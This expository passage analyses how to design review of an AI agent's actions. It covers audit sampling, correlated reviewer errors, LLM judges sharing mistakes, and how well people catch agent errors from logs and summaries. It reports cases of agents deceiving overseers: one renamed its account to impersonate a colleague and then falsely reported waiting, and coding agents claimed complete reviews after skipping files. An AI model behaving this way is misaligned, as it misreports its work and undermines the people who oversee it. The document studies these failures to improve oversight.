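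Letting users write the filter themselves was less effective. Participants who set rules in advance received an average of 10.9 prompts and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action. The participants who set rules mostly chose to be asked each time, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

### Finding what the filter missed

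The objection from the case for full disclosure still applies, because reviewers can't see the cases a filter wrongly withholds. Anthropic's 52 test actions, for example, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the classifier's true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

Random audits can reveal such mistakes, but only if the sample is large enough. If a share q of the unsent cases is harmful, an auditor who never makes a mistake and reads m of them has a probability of

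1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

of finding at least one. To make this 95%, the sample must contain

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

cases. The filter's miss rate determines q. If a share h of all cases is harmful, the filter holds back a share f of the harmful ones, and a share u of all cases goes unsent, then q = fh/u. In the invented example, h is 2%, u is 90% and f is 15%, so one unsent action in 300 is harmful. Other miss rates would require these samples, spread over many days:

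| Filter's miss rate | Harmful actions among 900 unsent | Sample with a perfect auditor | Sample with an auditor who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2,695 | 3,369 |
| 15% | 3 | 898 | 1,122 |
| 30% | 6 | 448 | 561 |
| 50% | 10 | 269 | 336 |

At 50 audits a day, an auditor who catches 80% of harmful actions would need 23 days to have a 95% chance of finding any sign of the example's 15% miss rate. Measuring the rate takes much longer. For a standard error of about a fifth of the true value, the auditor has to find around 25 harmful actions, which would take even a perfect auditor about 7,500 audits, or 150 days.

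Auditing also takes time away from ordinary review. If the reviewer in the example spends half of her 100 daily reviews on a random audit, she can read only the top 50 actions and catches about 11.5 harmful actions a day instead of 13.6. Having a second reviewer do the audits would avoid this loss.

Sampling just below the cutoff is quicker. Two of the three unsent harmful actions rank between 101 and 200, so a perfect auditor needs only 149 audits in that range for a 95% chance of finding one. But audits there would never find the third, which the monitor ranked among the safest 800. A designer who wants to find such mistakes has to sample from the whole list.

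Tan and colleagues recommend giving a random share of cases a full human review, partly because the results can also help improve the filter that selects what humans see. If the system is an agent, an auditor who reads an action after it has run can help correct the filter but may be too late to recover a deleted database. To prevent that harm, the designer would have to hold the sampled actions until the auditor had read them, which would delay many harmless actions for each harmful one she stopped.

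## The case for more reviewers, and the effect of correlated errors

Besides auditing the filter, a second reviewer can read the same cases as the first and catch what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the harmful cases she reads. If their errors are independent and either can block a case, a harmful case gets through only when both miss it, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. A third such reviewer would bring that down to 0.8%.

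Many safety-critical workplaces rely on this arithmetic. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses calculate the same dose, and two pilots monitor the same autopilot (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*).

The 4% depends on independence. Let m be each reviewer's miss rate on harmful cases. Let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses a case and 0 when she catches it, and let Y do the same for the second. X and Y each have mean m and variance m(1 − m), and the probability that both reviewers miss is E[XY]. The correlation between their errors is therefore

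ρ = (E[XY] − m²) / (m(1 − m))

and rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m at 20%, the pair misses 4% + 16% × ρ of harmful cases. At ρ = 0.5 that is 12%, three times the rate for independent reviewers. At ρ = 1 it is 20%, the same as for one reviewer alone.

Subtracting the joint miss rate from m gives the share of harmful cases that only the second reviewer catches, which is m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). This is above zero whenever ρ is below 1, so a second reviewer can be useful even if the two often make the same mistakes. At ρ = 0.5, the second reviewer cuts misses from 20% to 12%.

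### Who can block

A second reviewer also brings her own false alarms. How many of them matter depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless cases and all errors are independent:

| Rule | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can block | 96% | 9.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to block | 64% | 0.3% |
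| Three reviewers, any can block | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 89.6% | 0.7% |

Letting any one reviewer block an action catches the most harmful cases, but it nearly doubles the false alarms with two reviewers and nearly triples them with three. Requiring two reviewers to agree before blocking catches fewer harmful cases than using one reviewer. A majority vote of three catches more harmful cases than one reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, but it takes three times the work.

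When reviewers' errors are correlated, each of these rules performs more like a single reviewer. If the correlation ρ is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms, two reviewers catch 88% of harmful cases and block 7.4% of harmless ones when either can block a case alone. If both must agree to block, they catch 72% of harmful cases and block 2.6% of harmless ones.

### Two reviewers for the invented agent

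Suppose the designer in the running example hires a second reviewer, and either reviewer can block an action. Each can read 100 actions a day with full care. If they divide the top 200 between them, those actions include 19 harmful ones, and the reviewers catch 80% of them, or 15.2. If both read the top 100, which include 17 harmful ones, they catch

17 × (0.96 − 0.16ρ)

This is 16.3 if their errors are independent and 15.0 if ρ is 0.5. The plans tie when ρ is about 0.41, so a designer should send 100 actions if the correlation between the reviewers' errors is lower than that and 200 if it is higher. False alarms hardly affect the choice. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per reviewer, the divided list produces about nine a day and the shared list about eight, or six if ρ is 0.5 for false alarms too.

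The designer doesn't have to choose one plan for the whole list, however. If the first reviewer always reads the top 100, the second reviewer's time has three plausible uses:

| Second reviewer reads | Extra harmful actions caught per 100 readings, ρ = 0 | Same, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions 1 to 50, for the second time | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Actions 51 to 100, for the second time | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Actions 101 to 200, for the first time | 1.6 | 1.6 |

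The second reviewer should reread the top 50 actions and spend the rest of her day on actions nobody has read. If the two harmful actions between ranks 101 and 200 are evenly spread, the pair catches 16.6 harmful actions a day when their errors are independent and 15.5 when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. Both figures are higher than either simpler plan achieves at the same correlation. Rereading the top 50 remains worthwhile until ρ reaches about 0.64. The MASAI trial allocated second readings on a similar principle.

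In general, if a case has a probability p of being harmful and an unread case has a probability p′, a second reading of the first case is the better use of time when

p · m · (1 − ρ) > p′

When m is 20%, a case must be at least five times as risky as an unread one to justify a second reading, even if errors are independent. When ρ is 0.5, it must be at least ten times as risky.

### Why hard cases are enough

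Reviewers who never communicate can still have correlated errors, because some cases are harder than others. Let m(x) be the probability that a reviewer misses a harmful case x. Two equally skilled reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability m(x)². Averaged over all harmful cases, this is

E[m(x)²] = m² + Var(m(x))

so that ρ = Var(m(x)) / (m(1 − m)). Since a variance can't be negative, ρ is zero only if every harmful case is equally hard.

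Suppose that 20% of harmful actions are well disguised and each reviewer misses 70% of those, while she misses only 7.5% of the others. Her overall miss rate is still 20%. But two such reviewers jointly miss 10.25% of harmful actions instead of 4%, which makes ρ about 0.39. Nobody copied anyone, and on any particular action their errors are independent. Forbidding them to talk would change nothing. (Copying, or reading the same misleading summary, would add to the correlation.)

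A second reviewer with different weaknesses would help much more. If she also misses 70% of one fifth of the harmful actions, but a different fifth from the first reviewer, the pair misses only 2.4% of all harmful actions. That is lower than if their errors were independent, because each reviewer catches most of the actions that the other tends to miss.

### Votes and averages

The best-known argument for large panels is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) explains that if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty. Three independent reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions would miss 10.4% by majority vote, and nine would miss 2%.

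The well-disguised actions remove this benefit. A majority vote of three reviewers then misses 17.0% of harmful actions, a majority vote of nine misses 18.0%, and a very large panel misses 20%, no better than one reviewer. A reviewer is more likely than not to miss a disguised action, so adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to miss it. If any single reviewer can block an action, adding reviewers still helps, and nine would miss only 0.8% of harmful actions. But if each reviewer independently raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions, those nine would also block 37% of harmless actions.

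When reviewers give numbers, such as risk estimates that the designer averages, correlation has a simpler effect. If each estimate has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of independent estimates would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 and a thousand are worth just under two. Averaging also leaves untouched any bias that the reviewers share. If all of them put the risk ten points too low, so does the average.

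The ceiling of 1/ρ holds for averages, but it doesn't limit what reviewers can catch when any one of them can block an action. In the example with disguised actions, the formula gives nine reviewers an effective number of about 2.2, yet they miss no more than three independent reviewers would.

### Programs by people who never met

The classic test of independence used programs instead of reviewers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on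 a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected result would have been such joint failures on 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than the total suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.3. Other pairs had no failures in common, so a designer who had bought two of the programs could have learned little about that pair from an average correlation.

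Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame. The students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, and several made the same geometric mistakes, such as overlooking one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line. But the same mistake didn't always produce the same failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, but it made programs fail together on only eight tests.

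Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent replication had a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 such failures were expected.

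Using different programming languages did little to make the programs fail on different tests. Shape of Code counts at least 424 joint failures among the programs within each language. Since the total across all three languages was only 429, nearly the same tests must have caused failures in each. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits the hard-cases explanation better than copying does.

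Although the failures were far from independent, majority voting removed about two-thirds of them. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority of three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. These figures come from versions of one small program with an exact right answer, so they support the general point that voting helps despite correlated errors more than any particular value for human review.

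### People who check in pairs

Pairs of people may also do worse because people, unlike programs, can make less effort when they know that someone else is checking too, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count checked less and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The two partners together did no better than one person.

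Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. The loss therefore seems to come from how the organisation assigns responsibility, which a designer can change.

For the invented agent, loafing alone could make separate lists the better of the two simpler plans. If two reviewers who share the top 100 each catch 60% of the harmful actions in it instead of 80%, together they catch 14.3 a day even with independent errors, while reviewers with separate lists catch 15.2. The benefit of sharing disappears once each reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to about 67%.

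Cymek's later experiments found much less loafing. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among noise and similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone and 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Nobody saw a partner's marks. People in pairs searched for as long as people working alone. The pairs' combined results included 70.9% of the targets, compared with 39.8% for one person. False alarms rose from 1.6 per person to 3.0 per pair.

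The inspectors' misses were also close to independent. First inspectors found about half of the targets and second inspectors about 46%, so pairs would have found roughly 73% if their errors were independent. They actually found 70.9%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.07. Several participants found each target, so most misses probably came from hurried searching rather than from targets that hardly anyone could recognise. The correlation may be much higher when reviewers have to understand what they find as well as notice it.

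In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but were scripted to be highly reliable. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, although the latter difference could be chance. In the last quarter of the images, the script stopped marking targets, as if the first inspector had tired. Second inspectors then found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs still found 67%.

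Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found stronger effects when people had several tasks at once. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, though the pairs still found more defects than individuals. In a proofreading task, the second reader missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague but not after a less reliable one. Designers who add a second reviewer can reduce these risks by hiding the first reviewer's verdict and giving each reviewer individual feedback.

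### AI models as reviewers

An AI model costs far less than a person as an extra reviewer, which makes large panels tempting. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items that asked, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one chosen by most of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Under the formula for averages, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

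The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These results are partly due to averaging a strong model with weaker ones, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, the average correlation of 0.39 is just below the 0.41 at which the two simpler plans for the invented agent tie, so only an estimate from the actual task could show which plan is better.

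Enlarging the panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on tasks of the same kind. The same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely they reproduced the spread of human answers, so an effective number means little without the purpose it was calculated for.

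Two larger studies suggest that better models share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on another (13% expected by chance). These percentages are not values of ρ, which depends on how often two models are wrong together, whichever wrong answers they give. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

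*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement accurate models would show by chance. When models marked other models' answers without an answer key, each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large model rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a better model from another company as 67% correct. Correlated errors are especially harmful in review because a reviewer that shares the mistakes of the system it checks will tend to approve them.

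How hard people find the questions explains little of this. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset to items on which people disagreed, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The models may make the same mistakes on questions that people find easy, perhaps because they learned from similar data. If so, a person and a model might make a better pair than two models, but none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. If errors have continued to become more alike as accuracy rises, the newer models' errors may be more alike.

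### What another reviewer has to add

A second reading is worth its cost if the harm it prevents outweighs the extra false alarms and the time. Let b be the benefit of blocking a harmful case, c the cost of blocking a harmless one, k the cost of a reading, f each reviewer's false alarm rate and ρ_f the correlation between their false alarms. If either reviewer can block, the condition is

p · m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) · b > (1 − p) · f(1 − f)(1 − ρ_f) · c + k

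At ρ = 0.5, a second reviewer of the agent's top 50 actions catches about one more harmful action for every 45 they read. At three minutes per action, that is a little over two hours of work, which seems worthwhile if the harmful action would have deleted a customer's database. For actions 51 to 100, catching one more harmful action takes over ten hours.

The most accurate candidate isn't always the best reviewer to add, because the benefit shrinks as ρ rises. If the first reviewer misses 20% of harmful cases, adding one who independently misses 40% leaves a joint miss rate of 8%, while adding one who misses 20% with ρ = 0.5 leaves 12%. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in majority votes by panels of five or seven models. Replacing up to two strong but similar models with individually weaker ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models ranked between first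 and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd.

Sometimes no candidate reviewer has the missing knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that broke specialist conventions and had four AI reviewers from three model families each look for them five times. Only one reviewer noticed that a program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, but it did so every time, so adding that reviewer would have been well worthwhile. All four missed a violated medical coding rule in every run, and there a copy of the coding manual would have been more useful than a fifth reviewer. Tests written from the conventions caught all five bugs, although Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were.

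To estimate ρ, a designer needs cases known to be harmful that both reviewers have judged separately. Planted cases could serve if they are as varied as real ones. Airport scanners already insert fake threats into luggage images to keep screeners alert. The method has limits where misses are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between programs that almost never fail.

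Both reviewers must also record their verdicts before seeing each other's. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show that shared errors and copying can leave identical public records, even though hiding the first verdict would stop only the copying. A designer who keeps only the final verdicts can't tell whether to separate the reviewers or replace one of them.

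## Do shorter records help people catch an AI agent's errors?

A risk score is a single number, but an AI agent leaves a record of many steps, only a few of which may matter. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the record includes the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them, its exchanges with other programs and its outputs.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent instead renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events, but the agent's only external changes were renaming the account and sending the message. A summary of the agent's status reports would describe a harmless delay.

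Full logs often contain the evidence a reviewer needs. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the classification. A shorter record could help a person find this evidence, but an agent that overlooked the evidence may also leave it out of its summary.

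### What each kind of record leaves out

A designer can show a reviewer anything from the complete log to the result alone:

| What the reviewer sees | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Full log, with every action and screenshot | Anything the agent never looked for or recorded wrongly |
| Log with summaries of groups of steps | Mistakes within a step, unless she opens it |
| Flowchart of the main actions | How well the agent carried out each action |
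| List of requirements and assumptions | The order of events, and any assumption that nobody listed |
| Result only | How the agent reached it |

A shorter record made only from the agent's log contains no information that the log lacks, so it can help reviewers only by making the important parts easier to find or understand.

Summaries can also change what the log means. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that they can turn "not checked" into "verified". It also cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they should have reviewed in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Relying on the agent's own account would therefore have misled a reviewer in more than half of all runs.

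Showing reviewers only the result can hide even more. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who saw only the answer might not have realised that this had happened.

Reviewers also skip parts of the record themselves. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that software developers did little monitoring while an agent worked and mostly reviewed what it had done afterwards. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, some developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Sending these developers the full log wouldn't ensure that they read it.

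### Three studies of a browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a system whose AI agent operates a web browser and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, using a log with screenshots and summaries. They could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a cooking site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none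 of them worked out the right answer. These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together, so they don't show how often people caught the agent's errors.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, but reading it more carefully wouldn't have revealed every error. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Even an accurate summary of the log would have repeated this error, which the participant could have found by checking the cart.

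For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a written justification with links to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum memberships didn't want to bring guests. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could still open the full log:

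| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

(For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a right response.)

The list did best, but the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants took longest with the list and opened the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked text. Some of the list's success may therefore have come from the full log.

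Participants' explanations suggest why a flowchart might perform badly. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log with its summaries for four answers, and the same log plus a guide for the other four. The guide listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the relevant part of the log. The researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each task.

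Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the guide, a difference of two answers out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report also make it possible to work out the number of errors caught:

| | Ordinary log | Log with guide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
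| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54% of the wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements all came from fewer false alarms. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The time savings are also small enough to be due to chance. Participants who missed an error felt more confident with the guide. This was the clearest effect, but it was only just statistically significant.

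The guide's green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers ticked every requirement that the agent had met according to its record, even if the record was wrong. An automatic summary based only on the log would have the same weakness. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

### A coding agent whose mistakes passed the tests

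People can miss errors even when they have little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks, each requiring a single function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a defect that the tests didn't detect in the other two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

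Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, a function that was supposed to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To catch the error, a participant had to think of that test or spot the mistake in the code.

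Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the review got | Silent defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

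In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. A shorter account of the agent's work would have helped them only if it had led them to a better test.

Participants improved without any change to the record. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

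A visible failure may also have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence because the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, a record that looks normal may make reviewers less careful with the next one.

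### A reviewer allowed only a few lookups

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, limited how many facts a reviewer could check. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the experiment doesn't measure people. It read short financial briefs, each with nine figures on three companies, and could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' financial statements. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 25 briefs for every limit:

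| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Nine lookups were enough to check every line. With one, the reviewing model found the wrong figure about twice as often as it would have by picking a line at random, so it had some idea of where to look. Each further lookup raised its success rate by only eight or nine percentage points on average. The model could already read the whole brief, so a shorter one wouldn't have let it check more lines. A note pointing to the suspicious line might have helped.

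In another of Lijo's experiments, the reviewer, a model, could make unlimited lookups. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained an error. The model caught every error when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had an error afterwards. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so the false rate did harm by reducing the number of checks.

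A summary that reports "no problems found" might have a similar effect on a person, but this experiment can't show that. The model's choices also largely followed from the exact penalties its instructions gave for lookups and missed errors, and people rarely have instructions that exact.

### Speed, confidence and catch rate

A designer could call a shorter record an improvement because reviewers finish sooner, feel more confident or catch more errors. The experiments show that these outcomes can change independently.

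A reviewer may finish sooner because she found the evidence quickly or because she stopped looking. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Fixing the defect took some of the extra time, but a designer who judged reviewers by speed would still have rewarded many failures to fix it.

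Lijo offers a way to weigh time against errors. Suppose a shorter record saves t minutes per case but raises the number of missed errors per case by δ. It saves time overall only if dealing with each missed error takes less than

t/δ

minutes. If a summary saves the invented agent's reviewer one minute on each of 100 actions but makes her miss one more harmful action a day, the limit is 1/0.01, or 100 minutes. Restoring a deleted database could easily take longer.

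The same calculation applies to an experiment in which consultants solved a business problem with or without GPT-4. Those who used it and had some training in prompting took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without it, but were right 60% of the time rather than 84.5%. The time saved was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

A confident reviewer is less likely to open the full log or ask a colleague for a second opinion.

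Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more informative than asking how confident they are. Sixteen participants in the coding study fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they fixed the defect. But people who usually rated themselves highly weren't necessarily more thorough than others, so a designer would have to compare each reviewer's rating with that person's usual rating. If bonuses or blame depended on the ratings, reviewers would probably stop rating themselves honestly.

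### Too much text, the wrong checks or too little knowledge

Long records slow people down. Participants in the browsing studies complained about the volume of text, and the guide seemed to help them find errors faster. A log of several thousand lines probably needs some kind of summary. But shortening the text isn't enough, because participants in the coding study left most silent defects unfixed even though the study involved only single functions.

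Choosing what to check seems to have been a bigger problem in the coding study. Reviewers with that problem need a different kind of summary, one that lists what nobody has checked. For the function that added up charges, the most useful line might be "the tests did not include a refund". For the aquarium task, it might be "the agent estimated the child's price". The list has to be short enough to read, but its main value is in helping reviewers decide where to look.

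If the agent writes this kind of list, it will leave out any assumption it never noticed. Reviewers who rely on the list could then all miss that assumption. A separate program could compare the agent's work with the original instructions, though it might overlook the same things.

Some reviewers also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A programmer who doesn't know how a function might fail can't design a test for that failure. A summary could suggest the test, but someone would still have to interpret the result. In such cases, the designer may need a more expert reviewer or reference material that the log doesn't contain.

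How well people catch errors also depends on how hard they try. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious task would have deserved more checking. Reviewers at work may therefore do better than these participants, or worse if they have hundreds of other actions to read.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a record's length. The second browsing study compared several short displays but used different tasks for each. The third study balanced the tasks but gave everyone the full log. In the coding study, everyone had the same kind of record, and Lijo varied the number of lookups instead of the amount of text.

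A direct test would take agent runs with known errors and randomly assign reviewers to see only the result, a list of assumptions, a summarised log or the full log, with no way to open anything else. It would also need far more data than the third browsing study, which had 24 judgements of wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, researchers would need about 140 such judgements for each display, even if all the judgements were independent.

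## How shared information makes reviewers err together

Testing each kind of record on one reviewer at a time can identify the best record for a reviewer working alone, but that record may be the wrong one for two reviewers. If both read the same summary and it leaves out the fact they need to spot an error, both will miss the error, however careful they are. Their errors are then correlated because of what the designer chose to send.

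### One summary, two readers

Suppose every harmful case contains one decisive fact, and a reviewer who notices it blocks the case. A program writes a summary of the record but omits the decisive fact 8% of the time. When the summary includes the fact, each reader still misses it 10% of the time. The full record always contains the fact, but the record is long and its readers miss the fact 25% of the time. Apart from the omissions, all misses are independent, and either reviewer can block a case. (All of these numbers are invented.)

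One reader of the summary misses

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 17.2%

of harmful cases. Two readers of the same summary both miss

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10² = 8.9%

| What the reviewers read | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, full record | 25% |
| One reviewer, summary | 17.2% |
| Two reviewers, same summary | 8.9% |
| Two reviewers, full record | 6.3% |
| Two reviewers, one with the summary and one with the full record | 4.3% |

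A single reviewer does better with the summary, but two reviewers do better if both read the full record, and best if one reads the summary and the other reads the full record. By the joint-miss formula, the errors of two summary readers correlate at about 0.42. Adding more readers of the same summary barely helps, because even a hundred of them would miss the fact in the 8% of cases where the summary omits it. Three readers of the full record would all miss it in only 1.6% of cases.

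Two readers with full records catch more harmful cases than two with summaries only if the full-record readers' errors are weakly correlated. If that correlation is ρ, both readers miss 6.25% + 18.75% × ρ of harmful cases, which exceeds the 8.9% missed with two summaries once ρ is above about 0.14. In the earlier example of well-disguised actions, differences in difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.39.

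Giving one reviewer the full record and the other a summary is safer. The main weakness is that a person may also overlook the facts a program leaves out, perhaps because nothing marks them as important. If the reader of the full record misses a share a of the omitted facts, and her overall miss rate is still 25%, the pair misses 2.5% + 7.2% × a of harmful cases. If a is 60%, that is 6.8%, which is still better than two summaries. The advantage disappears only when a reaches about 89%.

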